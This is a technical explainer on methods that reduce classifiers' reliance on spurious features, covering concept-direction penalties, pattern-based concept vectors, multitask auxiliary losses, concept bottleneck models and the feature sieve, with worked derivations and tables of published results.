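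On the X-rays, the best penalty strength was 10⁸ for VGG-16 and 5 × 10¹¹ for EfficientNet-B0. The squared slope depends on the scale of the activations and the length of v, so a strength that works in one network is a poor guide to what will work in another. Accuracy on artefact pictures rose with the strength up to a point and then fell, so the user needs validation pictures containing the artefact to find a good value. Training VGG-16 took about 20% longer with the penalty, compared with 73% longer with RRR, which has to compute slopes all the way back to the pixels.

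On CelebA, the slope along the collar direction nearly vanished, but the reliance on collars did not always go with it. The appendix by Dreyer and colleagues gives the average size of this slope, along with the share of each prediction that a heat-map method attributes to the collar's pixels:

| Network | Slope along v (relative units) | Share of heat map on the collar | Accuracy with collars |
|---|---|---|---|
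| VGG-16 | 0.92 → 0.09 | 13.6% → 2.3% | 82.8% → 92.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 1.92 → 0.04 | 19.2% → 9.1% | 58.3% → 75.3% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 1.47 → 0.00 | 26.1% → 21.3% | 58.3% → 77.6% |

After correction, ResNet-18 was still 20 points less accurate on photographs with collars than on those without. Photographs with collars may be harder for other reasons, but that would not explain why the heat map for EfficientNet-B0 changed so little. More likely, v captured only part of how that network represents collars.

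### Penalising an angle instead

Gupta, Saini and Narayanan (2023), in *Concept Distillation*, also fine-tune a trained network with a penalty based on a concept direction. Their concept loss is

L_C(x) = |cos(∇L(a(x)), v)|

∇L is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activation, rather than the gradient of the class score. The cosine, which is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors, is 0 when a small step along v leaves the loss unchanged, 1 when the gradient points along v, and −1 when it points directly away from v. Fine-tuning minimises L + λL_C. To make the network more sensitive to a concept, the user replaces L_C with 1 − L_C.

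In the toy model there is only one output, so the gradient of the loss is a multiple of the gradient of f. For f = c + 3s, the absolute cosine is therefore 3/√(1² + 3²) ≈ 0.95. It behaves quite differently from the squared penalty when the weights change:

| Model | Absolute cosine | Squared penalty | Score for a blonde person in a collar |
|---|---|---|---|
| c + 3s | 0.95 | 9 | −2 |
| 0.1c + 0.3s | 0.95 | 0.09 | −0.2 |
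| 30c + 3s | 0.10 | 9 | 27 |
| 4c | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Shrinking all the weights tenfold cuts the squared penalty by a factor of 100, but the model still misclassifies the blonde person in a collar. The label loss usually prevents this shrinking because it requires outputs of +4 and −4, but a very strong penalty can outweigh it. Shrinking the weights doesn't change the cosine, which depends on the slope in s relative to the other slopes. That relative slope also determines whether a collar can overturn the answer.

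But the cosine also falls when the gradient grows in a useless direction. The model c + 3s + 30n, where n is noise, also has a cosine of 0.10, and it relies on collars as much as c + 3s does. Again, only the label loss discourages this. The choice of penalty may not matter much in practice. Dreyer and colleagues tried their own method on VGG-16 with square, absolute-value and cosine penalties, each at several strengths, and none was clearly better.

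The absolute value prevents overcorrection. Without it, the loss would be lowest at a cosine of −1, and training would push the network towards the opposite bias. But when the aim is to raise sensitivity, the absolute value doesn't determine the sign of the cosine. With v = (1, 0), the direction of hair colour, both 4c and −4c minimise 1 − L_C. The label loss has to rule out −4c, which classifies every blonde person as dark-haired. This works as long as the labels show whether the concept should raise or lower the network's output.

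### Prototypes for intermediate layers

A concept may be clearest at a layer in the middle of the network, where there is no label to compare the activation with. Gupta and colleagues construct a substitute. They sort the activations of each class into K clusters and treat the cluster centres P₁, …, P_K as the class's prototypes. For a picture of that class, the prototype loss is

L_p(x) = (1/K) Σₖ ‖a(x) − Pₖ‖²

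and its gradient replaces ∇L in the concept loss. As training changes the activations, they recompute the centres every so often and mix the new values with the old.

Taken literally, this changes what the penalty does. The gradient of L_p with respect to a(x) is 2(a(x) − P̄), where P̄ is the average of the centres. The loss is therefore smallest when a picture differs from its class average only in directions perpendicular to v. This reduces variation in the concept within a class, but if every zero in the training set is red, the class average for zeros is red too, and the formula does not remove that.

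The experiments support prototypes more strongly than the formula does. One dataset, ColorMNIST, gives each handwritten digit its own colour in training and reverses the colours for testing. When the concept directions came from a separate network (described below), test accuracy was 25.55% using the gradient of the class scores, 30.94% using the gradient of the final loss, 40.02% using fixed prototypes, and 41.83% using updated prototypes.

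Prototypes also need the earlier layers to change, so Gupta and colleagues cannot freeze those layers as Dreyer and colleagues do, and their concept directions could in principle go out of date. They tried re-estimating the directions during training but found no benefit, because fine-tuning was so short. Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues (2025), in *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, tested a loss that pulls activations towards wanted concept directions. Their test network had to detect squares, which always carried diagonal stripes in training but not in testing. Computing the directions once at the start worked best, and frequent re-estimation made training unstable.

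### Borrowing concepts from another network

A concept is hard to isolate in a biased network. If all the zeros in the training data are red, training does little to separate redness from the shape of a zero. Gupta and colleagues tested this by estimating a direction for red from plain patches of colour. In the biased network, activations for red patches had a cosine similarity of −0.023 with that direction, slightly lower than the −0.019 for red zeros, so the direction did not pick out red.

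They therefore take concepts from a teacher, a large network called DINO that learned from many unlabelled images. The teacher's activations live in a different space from those of the network under correction, the student, so a small translation network has to connect the two:

1. Run the concept pictures and some contrasting pictures through both networks, and train an autoencoder whose encoder turns the teacher's activations into something close to the student's.
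2. Fit a linear classifier to the translated activations of the two sets. Its weights are the concept direction v.
3. Fine-tune the student with the concept loss along v.

For red, the translated direction had a similarity of 0.287 with red patches and at most 0.044 in absolute value with digits. The translation remained imperfect, which may have helped, because a perfect one would reproduce the student's own activations, including their confusions. Larger translation networks matched the student more closely but led to worse accuracy.

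The teacher must also have learned the concept. Gupta and colleagues replaced DINO as the teacher with small networks trained on digits whose colours were biased to different degrees. With 5% biased colours in the teacher's training data, the student reached 40.47% accuracy. With 90%, it reached 23.23%, less than the 26.97% it achieved without a teacher. A teacher trained on grey digits had no colour bias, but it had not been trained on colour images, and its student reached only 23.6%.

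Another way to get cleaner concepts is to choose pictures unrelated to the task. In *Regularizing Model Gradients with Concepts to Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Yang, Liu and colleagues represent the unwanted concept with pictures from a web search or an image generator, and penalise the model's sensitivity to it. Their method, Concept Regularization (CReg), needs no labels for the spurious feature in the main dataset, and it outperformed standard training. By contrast, Dreyer and colleagues estimate the collar direction by comparing blonde people with and without collars. This keeps hair colour out of the direction, but it requires pictures of blonde people with collars, which are exceptions to the correlation and made up only 6% of their blonde pictures.

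### Results of Concept Distillation

Besides ColorMNIST, Gupta and colleagues used two other altered digit sets. In DecoyMNIST, a grey patch at the edge of the image indicates the digit, and in TextureMNIST, which they created, the digit's texture indicates it. The table compares their method with RRR and CDEP. CDEP also penalises a network's explanations, and here it used rules about the colour of individual pixels. The last column shows results for the concept loss combined with RRR's pixel penalty.

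| Dataset | Uncorrected | RRR | CDEP | Concept loss, no teacher | Concept loss with teacher | With teacher and pixel penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorMNIST | 0.1% | 0.1% | 31.0% | 26.97% | 41.83% | 50.93% |
| DecoyMNIST | 52.84% | 99.0% | 97.2% | 87.49% | 98.58% | 98.98% |
| TextureMNIST | 11.23% | 11.35% | 10.18% | 38.72% | 48.82% | 56.57% |

RRR again worked only when the spurious feature occupied a separate part of the image. Colour and texture cover the digit itself, so there is no separate region to mark. The concept loss helped with all three, but even its best result left half of the ColorMNIST digits misclassified, on a task where ordinary networks get about 1% wrong. With neither a teacher nor prototypes, accuracy was 9.96%, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

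The correction also helped with changes the network had not trained for. On digits with random colours, the corrected ColorMNIST network scored 46.62%, compared with 16.63% before correction and 37.40% for CDEP. When every pixel had a random colour, it scored 38.88%, compared with 15.87% before correction and 33.11% for CDEP.

BFFHQ is a more realistic test. The network learns to tell women from men using photographs of young women and old men, and is then tested on old women and young men. Accuracy rose from 56.87% to 63%, which is still modest for a choice between two answers. The best competing method reached 61.27%, but its results varied by more than three points between runs. The choice of concept pictures had little effect here, with accuracy between 62.8% and 63% whether old faces were contrasted with young faces, faces of all ages or random pictures from the internet.

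Gupta and colleagues also offer a drop in TCAV scores as evidence that the networks became less sensitive, but the accuracy figures are much better evidence. The score for colour fell from 0.52 to 0.21, and the score for age from 0.78 to 0.13. A neutral score is 0.5, so a score of 0.13 means that most slopes are now negative, not that they are small. The uncorrected network's colour score was already close to neutral, even though colour led it to misread nearly every test digit.

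The loss can also help outside classification. Gupta and colleagues applied it to a network that splits a photograph into the colours of the surfaces and the light falling on them. They penalised the surface output's sensitivity to lighting, using pictures of scenes under changing light to represent the concept. The error in the surface colours fell from 0.066 to 0.052, while training the original network for longer raised it to 0.080.

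### How noise tilts a concept direction

Both penalties depend on v, and the usual way of estimating v is flawed even when the concept pictures are good. It trains a linear classifier to separate two sets of activations and uses the classifier's weights as v. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) shows that these weights can point well away from the change in activations that the concept produces.

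For example, suppose a layer has two numbers, s + n and n, where s is the collar feature and n is the brightness of the room, which varies at random. Changing the collar moves the activation along (1, 0), since only the first number depends on s. But the first number alone is an unreliable guide to collars, because brightness also affects it. A classifier can do better by subtracting the second number from the first, which gives s exactly. Its weights are then (1, −1), which is 45 degrees from the true direction. The classifier uses the second number to cancel the noise from brightness, even though that number contains no information about collars.

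A simpler estimate avoids this. Take the average activation of the pictures with the concept and subtract the average of those without it:

v = mean(a with concept) − mean(a without concept)

In the example, n averages out and the result points along (1, 0). Pahde and colleagues call this a pattern-based direction, while Dreyer and colleagues earlier called the equivalent calculation a signal-CAV. Fitting the best linear prediction of the activation from the concept label gives the same direction. This reverses the classifier's task of predicting the label from the activation.

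Differences in scale also distort classifiers' weights. If one of the layer's numbers were twice as large in every picture, adding a collar would change it by twice as much, and the difference of averages would double too. But logistic regression without a ridge penalty would halve the corresponding weight, since the smaller weight would now have the same effect. Pahde and colleagues prove this and a more general version of the noise result that also covers support vector machines (SVMs), the most common classifiers for this purpose.

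Random mistakes in the concept labels do less damage to a pattern-based direction than to a classifier-based one. Suppose that a fraction p of the pictures labelled "collar" have none. Their average is (1 − p) times the true collar average plus p times the average without collars. Subtracting the average without collars leaves (1 − p) times the correct difference, so the vector becomes shorter but keeps its direction. In experiments with VGG-16 on skin images, the pattern-based direction remained accurate as the error rate rose, while the classifier-based ones deteriorated quickly. The argument fails if the mistakes are systematic, or if the concept pictures differ in some other respect. For example, if the people in collars also stand in brighter rooms, the difference of averages includes brightness.

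To measure the problem in real networks, Dreyer and colleagues took pictures without an artefact, added it, and recorded how the activations changed. The average change gives the true direction. For VGG-16, the difference of averages had a cosine similarity of more than 0.9 with the true direction, while directions from four kinds of linear classifier were all below 0.6. The agreement was lower for single pictures, partly because some artefacts are barely visible, such as a black timestamp on a dark background.

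A classifier's accuracy doesn't show whether its direction is well aligned with the concept. Pahde and colleagues found that classifier-based directions separated pictures with and without the concept better than pattern-based ones, even though they were less well aligned. *Probing the Probes* (2025) trained concept vectors without any examples of the target concept. These were only marginally worse at recognising it than ordinary vectors, which suggests that much of the ordinary vectors' accuracy also comes from spurious correlations. Gupta and colleagues keep any direction whose classifier is more than 70% accurate, so they could keep one that is poorly aligned.

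### Sensitivity left over from a misaligned direction

Consider what happens when training satisfies the penalty exactly but the direction is wrong. In the example with brightness, let the head's slopes in the two numbers be g₁ and g₂. A penalty along (1, −1) is zero when g₁ = g₂, and the output is then

g₁(s + n) + g₁n = g₁s + 2g₁n

The measured sensitivity is zero, yet the output still depends on collars, and now on brightness as well.

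The same calculation works for any layer. Let d be the true direction, v the estimated one and g the head's gradient, all with length 1, and let ρ = d · v be the alignment. The true direction splits into a part along v and a part at right angles to it:

d = ρv + √(1 − ρ²)u

where u has length 1 and is perpendicular to v. If the penalty is exactly zero, then g · v = 0, and the remaining sensitivity to the concept is

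g · d = √(1 − ρ²) (g · u)

Since g · u is at most 1, the sensitivity can be as large as √(1 − ρ²). This limit is 0.80 for an alignment ρ of 0.6 and 0.44 for 0.9, so the network can still rely heavily on the concept even when the direction seems well aligned. Lowering the limit to 0.10 requires an alignment of 0.995.

These are upper limits. A layer with hundreds of numbers has many directions perpendicular to v, and a gradient that pointed in one of them at random would have a much smaller g · u. But if collars still help to predict the labels, the label loss pushes the gradient towards a larger component along u, which the penalty does not measure. This could explain the CelebA results, where the slope along v fell almost to zero but some reliance on collars remained. The slope along v is therefore a poor measure of success, because training minimises it directly.

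### Corrections with pattern-based directions

Better directions should therefore improve the corrections. Pahde and colleagues tested this by running Right Reason ClArC with directions from four linear classifiers and with the difference of averages. They again brightened hand X-rays, and this time they put a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images. The table gives accuracy on images that all contain the artefact, and includes only the best of the four classifiers in each case.

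| Network | Artefact | Uncorrected | Best classifier-based direction | Pattern-based direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Brightness | 50% | 70% | 75% |
| VGG-16 | Timestamp | 28% | 37% | 69% |
| ResNet-50 | Brightness | 48% | 55% | 59% |
| ResNet-50 | Timestamp | 51% | 69% | 71% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Brightness | 46% | 75% | 75% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Timestamp | 55% | 67% | 72% |
| Vision transformer | Brightness | 38% | 62% | 61% |
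| Vision transformer | Timestamp | 67% | 72% | 73% |

The improvement for VGG-16 on timestamps is large. The share of its heat map on the timestamp also fell from 62% to 26%, whereas no classifier-based direction brought it below 54%. In the other networks the gain was at most five points, and sometimes zero. In an earlier version of the same study, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) found a case in which the pattern-based direction did clearly worse than logistic regression, reaching 67% compared with 74% for ResNet-18 on the brightened X-rays. They suspected that other useful signals correlated with brightness, in which case a difference of averages picks up more than the concept.

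Pahde and colleagues also corrected for a real artefact, the plasters (band-aids) in some of the skin photographs. The choice of direction made little difference to accuracy on photographs with plasters. In three of the four networks, the correction barely changed that accuracy, because the plasters had not reduced it much. In VGG-16, it rose from 75% to 79% with the pattern-based direction and to 78% with the best classifiers.

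The choice of direction also affects how sensitive a network appears before any correction. Pahde and colleagues generated pictures of cartoon birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as one shape of yellow beak, while the other parts varied at random. A network that recognises these birds has to be sensitive to the defining parts. For VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0, pattern-based directions gave TCAV scores as far from neutral as possible, while classifier-based directions understated the dependence. Someone relying on the classifier-based scores might wrongly conclude that a network needs no correction.

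Classifier-based directions remain useful for deciding whether a concept is present in a picture, since the classifier learned to do that. Delzer and Bender, whose independent comparison of correction methods includes Right Reason ClArC, likewise describe pattern-based directions as the better choice for penalising a slope when the activations are noisy.

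## Auxiliary tasks that lower or raise reliance on spurious features

A penalty on a named concept depends on an accurate concept direction. An auxiliary task doesn't require one, because it works through the shared layers, which have to carry the information used for both the main and auxiliary predictions. In the toy model, a second task about hair would encourage the shared layers to represent hair colour, c, and one about clothing would encourage them to represent collars, s. One study found that a second task increased reliance on spurious features, while another found that it reduced that reliance.

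### When the labels of two tasks are correlated

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation*, trace the harm to correlated labels. In a setting with two yes-or-no tasks, the labels Yₐ and Y_b are each +1 or −1 and agree with probability m. The input contains a factor Fₐ, which equals Yₐ plus random noise, up to scale, and a factor F_b, which is related to Y_b in the same way.

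If m is 0.9, F_b is a useful clue to Yₐ, because it indicates Y_b, which usually has the same value. But m may differ in new data, so F_b is a spurious feature for task a. Hu and colleagues work out the best possible classifier for task a when it receives both factors. Its log-odds for Yₐ = +1 are

2βₐFₐ + log[(m eᵘ + (1 − m)e⁻ᵘ) / (m e⁻ᵘ + (1 − m)eᵘ)], with u = β_bF_b

where each β is the factor's mean (for a label of +1) divided by its variance. When m is 0.5, the second term is zero and the classifier ignores F_b. When m is 1, the second term is 2u, so F_b counts as much for task a as for its own task. For m = 0.9, the slope in F_b is 1.6β_b near zero, compared with 2β_b in its own task.

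This formula doesn't depend on whether the network trains on one task or two. F_b is an equally good clue for a network trained on task a alone, so the proof by itself does not show that adding a second task does harm. But a network trained only on task a may never learn to extract F_b. With the second task, the shared layers have to extract it, and the part of the network that predicts Yₐ can then easily use it.

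To measure the effect, Hu and colleagues define a spurious score. For each factor F, they add up the absolute slopes of the output for the correct label over all examples:

G(F) = Σₓ |∂f_y(x)/∂F|

The spurious score is the sum of G over the spurious factors divided by the sum of G over all factors. For the toy model c + 3s, the score is 3/(1 + 3) = 0.75, and for 4c it is 0.

They compared networks trained on one task with networks trained on two, using two artificial datasets. The first, Multi-SEM, follows the recipe above but uses a different m for testing. In the second, Multi-MNIST, each picture shows two handwritten digits side by side, and each task is to name one of them. Training and testing use different pairs of digits, so the left digit is a misleading clue to the right one.

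| Dataset | Training | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Spurious score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-SEM | One task | 93.1% | 90.6% | 0.128 |
| Multi-SEM | Two tasks | 93.6% | 88.2% | 0.246 |
| Multi-MNIST | One task | 98.1% | 87.4% | 0.261 |
| Multi-MNIST | Two tasks | 98.7% | 84.6% | 0.328 |

Greater reliance on the other task's factor can explain why the networks with two tasks had lower validation accuracy. Interference between the tasks during training can't be the cause, because these networks fitted the training data slightly better.

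In an appendix experiment that increases the number of tasks from two to eight, validation accuracy with shared training falls from 84.6% to 71.9%, and the spurious score rises from 0.328 to 0.594. Some of this would happen without shared training, because each added task brings in a factor that is irrelevant to the others. Networks trained on one task at a time also get worse, with accuracy falling from 87.4% to 79.7% and the spurious score rising from 0.261 to 0.435. But the gap between the shared and single-task spurious scores more than doubles. The appendix labels these results Multi-SEM, but the two-task figures exactly match those for Multi-MNIST, so it is unclear which dataset the other figures describe.

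### Separate modules with learned routing

Hu and colleagues' remedy is to stop sharing everything. They replace the shared layers with several modules, usually eight, which all receive the same input x. Task t combines the modules' outputs Φᵢ(x) using its own routing weights Aₜᵢ, which lie between 0 and 1, and a final predictor fₜ:

ŷₜ = fₜ(Σᵢ AₜᵢΦᵢ(x))

With two digits, we would like some modules to read the left digit and others the right, and each task to use only the modules for its own digit. The ordinary loss does not guarantee this, so training adds three penalties:

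- The first penalises correlations between the outputs of different modules, which discourages a module from mixing the two digits.
- The second penalises large routing weights, so that each task uses few modules. A balancing term keeps the tasks from all crowding into the same few.
- The third compares two datasets. For each task, it takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the routing weights, once on the training data and once on the validation data, and penalises the difference.

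Only the third penalty can distinguish a spurious feature from a core one. A module that reads the left digit helps to identify the right digit in the training data but not in the validation data, where the digits are paired differently, so its gradients on the two datasets disagree. This works only if the correlation differs between the datasets, so the method uses information that the training set lacks. For a fair comparison, Hu and colleagues added the validation data to the training sets of the competing methods.

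On Multi-MNIST, the full method reached 91.5%, compared with 84.6% for ordinary sharing and 87.4% for separate networks. It reached 88.2% without the penalty on correlated modules and 89.1% without the penalties on routing. The average improvement over ordinary sharing across this and four more realistic datasets was 5.5%, or 3.0% without the comparison of datasets.

One of those datasets contains film ratings. Each genre is a separate task, and the inputs include the words in the film's title. Under ordinary training, the predictor for children's films used a module that responded to words such as "die", and this module made predictions worse on later films. With the penalties, the corresponding module responded to "Alice" and "Jungle" instead. This is a single hand-picked case. The suggested cause is that "club" appears in the titles of both children's and crime films, but this is a guess.

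The same experiments show that sharing a network between tasks is often useful. On photographs of indoor scenes, where the tasks were to label objects, estimate depth and find the orientation of surfaces, separate networks did 12.2% worse than a shared one. These tasks plausibly need many of the same features, whereas the left digit is useless for identifying the right digit.

### Reconstructing noisy inputs

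In *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes* (Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues, 2023), the second task has no separate labels. The network has to reconstruct an input from a noisy copy. It learns to remove this noise, unlike the noise that acts as a penalty on slopes.

In a small illustrative example, the core feature has mean +1 or −1, depending on the label, and variance 0.6 around that mean. The spurious feature also has mean +1 or −1, which agrees with the label in 900 of 1,000 training examples, but its variance is only 0.1. A model trained in the ordinary way relies more on the spurious feature because that feature is less noisy.

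Now add noise ε with mean zero and variance q to a feature x, and reconstruct x by multiplying the noisy value by a weight w. The expected squared error is

E[(x − w(x + ε))²] = (1 − w)²E[x²] + w²q

since the product of x and ε averages to zero. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w = E[x²] / (E[x²] + q)

The average of x² is the variance plus the squared mean, so it is 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 for the core feature and 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 for the spurious one. With q = 1, the best weights are 1.6/2.6 ≈ 0.62 for the core feature and 1.1/2.1 ≈ 0.52 for the spurious one. The core feature gets a larger weight because it varies more, even though that variation makes it a less reliable sign of the label.

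Reconstruction favours features that vary more, whether or not they are core. If the spurious feature were amplified by √3, like the collar signal in the toy model, its average square would be 3.3 and its best weight 3.3/4.3 ≈ 0.77, well above the core feature's. In a photograph, a background that fills most of the picture could have the same advantage. So reconstruction can favour core features, as it does in this example, but it is not guaranteed to do so on real images.

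### Why the shared layer needs a limit

Even in the example, the preference is weak. The shared layer passes on the core feature with weight 0.62 and the spurious one with weight 0.52, so the label predictor still receives both. It can rescale them and rely on the spurious feature as before.

The preference determines which feature the layer keeps when its total weight is too limited for both. Suppose that the two weights may add up to at most 0.1. Putting all of it on the core feature reduces the total reconstruction error by about 0.29, while putting it all on the spurious feature reduces the error by about 0.20. Each further increase in a weight reduces the error by less, so dividing the weight becomes better once the core feature has received about 0.19. Below that, the best solution for reconstruction drops the spurious feature altogether.

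Kulkarni and colleagues tested this with a linear model whose shared layer has one weight for each feature. They fixed the sum of the absolute values of these weights at either 0.1 or 10. They also penalised the label predictor's weights, so amplifying a faint signal from the shared layer incurs a larger penalty. The table shows accuracy on the worst group.

| Training | Sum of shared weights 0.1 | Sum of shared weights 10 |
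|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 64.15% | 48.30% |
| Labels and reconstruction | 94.02% | 0.0% |

Reconstruction raised worst-group accuracy by 30 points when the limit was tight, but with a loose limit it led to a model that got every example in the worst group wrong.

For real data, they fine-tuned networks that had already learned to fill in missing parts of images or sentences, and kept this as the second task. Because a large network has no single weight for each feature, they instead penalised the absolute values of the activations in the last shared layer. They used Waterbirds and a subset of CivilComments, in which the network has to recognise toxic comments and tends to rely on mentions of groups such as Muslims or women. The table gives worst-group accuracy. Standard training and the other versions differ only in the terms added to the loss. For the "group labels" columns, they selected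 the model using validation examples labelled by group.

| Added to standard training | Waterbirds, no group labels | Waterbirds, group labels | CivilComments subset, no group labels | CivilComments subset, group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.1% | 85.4% | 51.6% | 67.4% |
| Activation penalty | 82.0% | 86.4% | 51.6% | 66.3% |
| Filling-in task | 80.1% | 85.3% | 58.3% | 68.5% |
| Both | 83.3% | 87.5% | 53.7% | 69.4% |

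On Waterbirds, the second task brought no gain without the penalty, as the linear example would suggest. But without group labels, the penalty alone produced more than half of the improvement on Waterbirds, and on the comments the second task did best without the penalty. Most of the differences are also no larger than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of up to 6.6 points. The evidence from real data is therefore much weaker than the evidence from the linear model, where the gain was 30 points.

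The choice of auxiliary task mattered for text but not much for images. On Waterbirds, recognising whether two altered pictures came from the same original involves no reconstruction, yet it worked about as well as filling in missing parts. On the comments, predicting each next word gave no improvement. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that this task suits BERT badly because BERT is a language model built to read text in both directions.

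The method also depended on pretraining. With a network trained from scratch on Waterbirds and selected using group labels, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 12.0%, compared with 10.1% for standard training. Training a second model with extra weight on a first model's mistakes reached 49.9%. Filling in missing parts of an image is hard to learn from fewer than 5,000 images, and an auxiliary task that the network can't solve does little to shape its shared layers.

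### What decides whether a second task helps

In Multi-MNIST, naming the left digit requires the same feature that misleads the network about the right digit. In the linear example, reconstruction requires both features, but the core feature slightly more. The first question about an auxiliary task is therefore which features the network must extract to solve it.

The auxiliary task's labels also matter. Suppose we add the task of judging whether a person has fair eyebrows. If fair eyebrows always accompany blonde hair in the training photographs, collars predict the eyebrow label as well as they predict the hair label, so the added task doesn't force the network to look at hair. Predicting the exact shade of hair would be a better task. Shades vary among blonde people, and collars don't predict which shade a person has, so the network has to look at the hair.

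The amount of sharing determines how strongly the second task constrains the first. Hu and colleagues reduce sharing, while Kulkarni and colleagues fit more into less space. Which approach is better depends on the second task, because a small shared layer forces both predictions to use the same few features. If the second task is to predict the shade of hair, the layer will mostly keep hair colour, as we want. If it is to classify necklines, the layer may keep little except collars, and separate modules would be safer. In a large shared layer, the second task adds its own features without displacing others. This doesn't help if the label predictor still relies on collars, and it does harm if the added features include collars.

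An auxiliary task also needs the main training data to include exceptions to the spurious pattern. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, trained BERT to judge whether two questions have the same meaning. In the training data, two questions made of the same words nearly always have the same meaning. On test pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?", BERT scored 36.1%. Training it on related language datasets at the same time raised this to 45.9%.

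Tu and colleagues then removed 228 exceptions (pairs with the same words but different meanings) from the main dataset of 364,000 pairs. Accuracy fell to 38.2%, erasing nearly all of the gain. Removing 228 random pairs reduced it only to 44.3%, as did removing 727 similar exceptions from one of the auxiliary datasets. The extra tasks had mostly helped BERT learn from the few exceptions in the main data, and they could not replace those exceptions. The extra tasks also helped RoBERTa, a larger-scale relative of BERT, on these question pairs, but not on a second test, where it already did well without them.

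### Concepts as the second task

Someone who knows the core features can train the network to predict them. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts from the picture, such as the colour of a bird's beak and wings, and then predicts the species from those concepts alone. Such models are often less accurate than ordinary ones, partly because the concept list omits useful information.

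*Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models* (Sheth and Kahou, 2023) adds a second label predictor to recover some of this accuracy. This predictor predicts the species directly from the layer that also feeds the concept predictors. The final answer still comes only from the concepts, so the direct prediction is the auxiliary task, and it shapes the features used to predict the concepts. The loss for this "cooperative concept bottleneck model" is a weighted sum of the errors for the concepts, the direct label and the final label, plus a term called the concept orthogonal loss.

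This last term compares pairs of pictures by the cosine similarity of their activations in the shared layer. For each concept, let d₁ be the similarity of pairs with the same value, such as two birds with yellow beaks, and d₂ the similarity of pairs with different values. The loss is

L = (1 − d₁) + λ|d₂|

With the similarities averaged over pairs, the loss is smallest when activations with the same concept value point in the same direction and activations with different values are at right angles. Sheth and Kahou intend it to give each concept its own direction, but the formula does not quite do that, because all the concepts use the same activation. If two birds have the same wing colour but different beaks, the loss pulls their activations together for wing colour and pushes them apart for beaks. It still raised concept prediction accuracy from 93.9% to 97.3%. Other regularisers go further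 and fix where in a layer each concept is represented.

To test for spurious features, Sheth and Kahou gave each bird species its own background colour, which appeared in 80% of the species' training pictures but only 30% of its shifted test pictures. They also trained networks to tell women from men on a version of CelebA in which blonde hair was correlated with being a woman, then tested them on pictures with more blond men.

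| Model | Birds, same correlation | Birds, shifted | CelebA, same correlation | CelebA, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 86.9% | 27.7% | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| Concept bottleneck, trained jointly | 83.6% | 32.9% | 94.7% | 80.1% |
| Cooperative version | 84.9% | 35.4% | 95.4% | 81.3% |
| With concept orthogonal loss | 85.8% | 36.2% | 95.9% | 82.0% |

Most of the improvement on bird images with changed backgrounds comes from training the network to predict concepts. The direct label predictor adds 2.5 points and the orthogonal loss another 0.8, with a margin of error of more than two points on each figure. Even the best model loses about 50 points when the backgrounds change. Part of this loss is probably due to correlated labels. The background colour indicates the species, which largely determines beak colour, so the network can also use the background to predict the concepts.

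Concept models did less to protect against random noise. When Sheth and Kahou blurred the bird pictures or added noise, snow and similar disturbances, average accuracy was 63.3% without concepts, 63.4% with the joint bottleneck and 64.9% with the full method. Noise in the concept labels lowered accuracy less than these disturbances did. Sheth and Kahou added random numbers to the labels at ten strengths, each used for a different group of 20 species, so the amount of noise was itself a clue to the species. The full method still did best, but its accuracy fell from 84.1% with clean labels to 72.7%, while the joint bottleneck's fell less, from 80.1% to 71.0%.

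### The feature sieve

Concept labels are expensive, and someone has to know which concepts matter. The feature sieve, from *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (Tiwari and Shenoy, 2023), uses an auxiliary predictor to find features that the network should stop using. It relies on the idea that spurious features are often simple, and that simple features are already available in early layers. The procedure alternates between two steps:

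1. Attach a small extra predictor to an early or middle layer and train it to predict the label. Its errors don't change the main network, so it has to make do with the features already there. Meanwhile, the main network trains as usual.
2. At regular intervals, freeze the extra predictor and adjust only the layers before it, so that it gives every class the same probability.

For n classes, the second step minimises the forgetting loss

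L_f = −(1/n) Σₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the probability that the extra predictor gives to class k. This is smallest when every pₖ is 1/n, which means that the predictor can no longer tell the classes apart. Jacobsen and colleagues also trained a second classifier against the network, but they wanted to move information about the class to where the main classifier would use it. The sieve tries to erase it from the early layers, so that later layers have to build on something else.

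In the toy model, the network erases collars and keeps hair colour if the extra predictor can detect only collars, but it erases hair colour too if the predictor can also detect that. The predictor's position and size therefore control what the sieve removes, as do the strength and frequency of the erasing step. Tiwari and Shenoy choose all of these settings by accuracy on validation data.

Tiwari and Shenoy first tested the sieve on pictures with two perfectly predictive features, one simple and one complex. With coloured digits, a network trained in the ordinary way relied on colour, and its accuracy was 57% when the colours were random. With the sieve, tuned on pictures with random colours, accuracy was 99.5%. In a harder test, every 0 appeared with a photograph of a car and every 1 with a photograph of a truck. The sieve stopped the network from using the digits, but this did not ensure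 that it learned to tell cars from trucks. When the digits were random, accuracy rose only from 58.1% to 62.4%, where guessing would give 50%. When they instead tuned the sieve on pictures in which only the simple feature was reliable, the network kept using that feature, so the choice of validation data determines which feature the network uses.

The gains were larger on realistic data. BAR contains photographs of six activities, such as climbing, and its test set leaves out each activity's usual backgrounds. The sieve raised accuracy on BAR from 35.3% with standard training to 65.8% when settings were chosen on held-out training pictures, and from 51.9% to 72.1% when they were chosen on pictures like those in the test set. On CelebA, accuracy averaged over the groups defined by hair colour and gender rose from 70.3% to 89.0%.

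Tiwari and Shenoy stress that the sieve needs no labels for spurious features. But for CelebA, they chose the settings using this same average over groups, which requires gender labels for the validation pictures. The BAR result with held-out training pictures is better evidence for their claim, because none of those pictures breaks the correlation.

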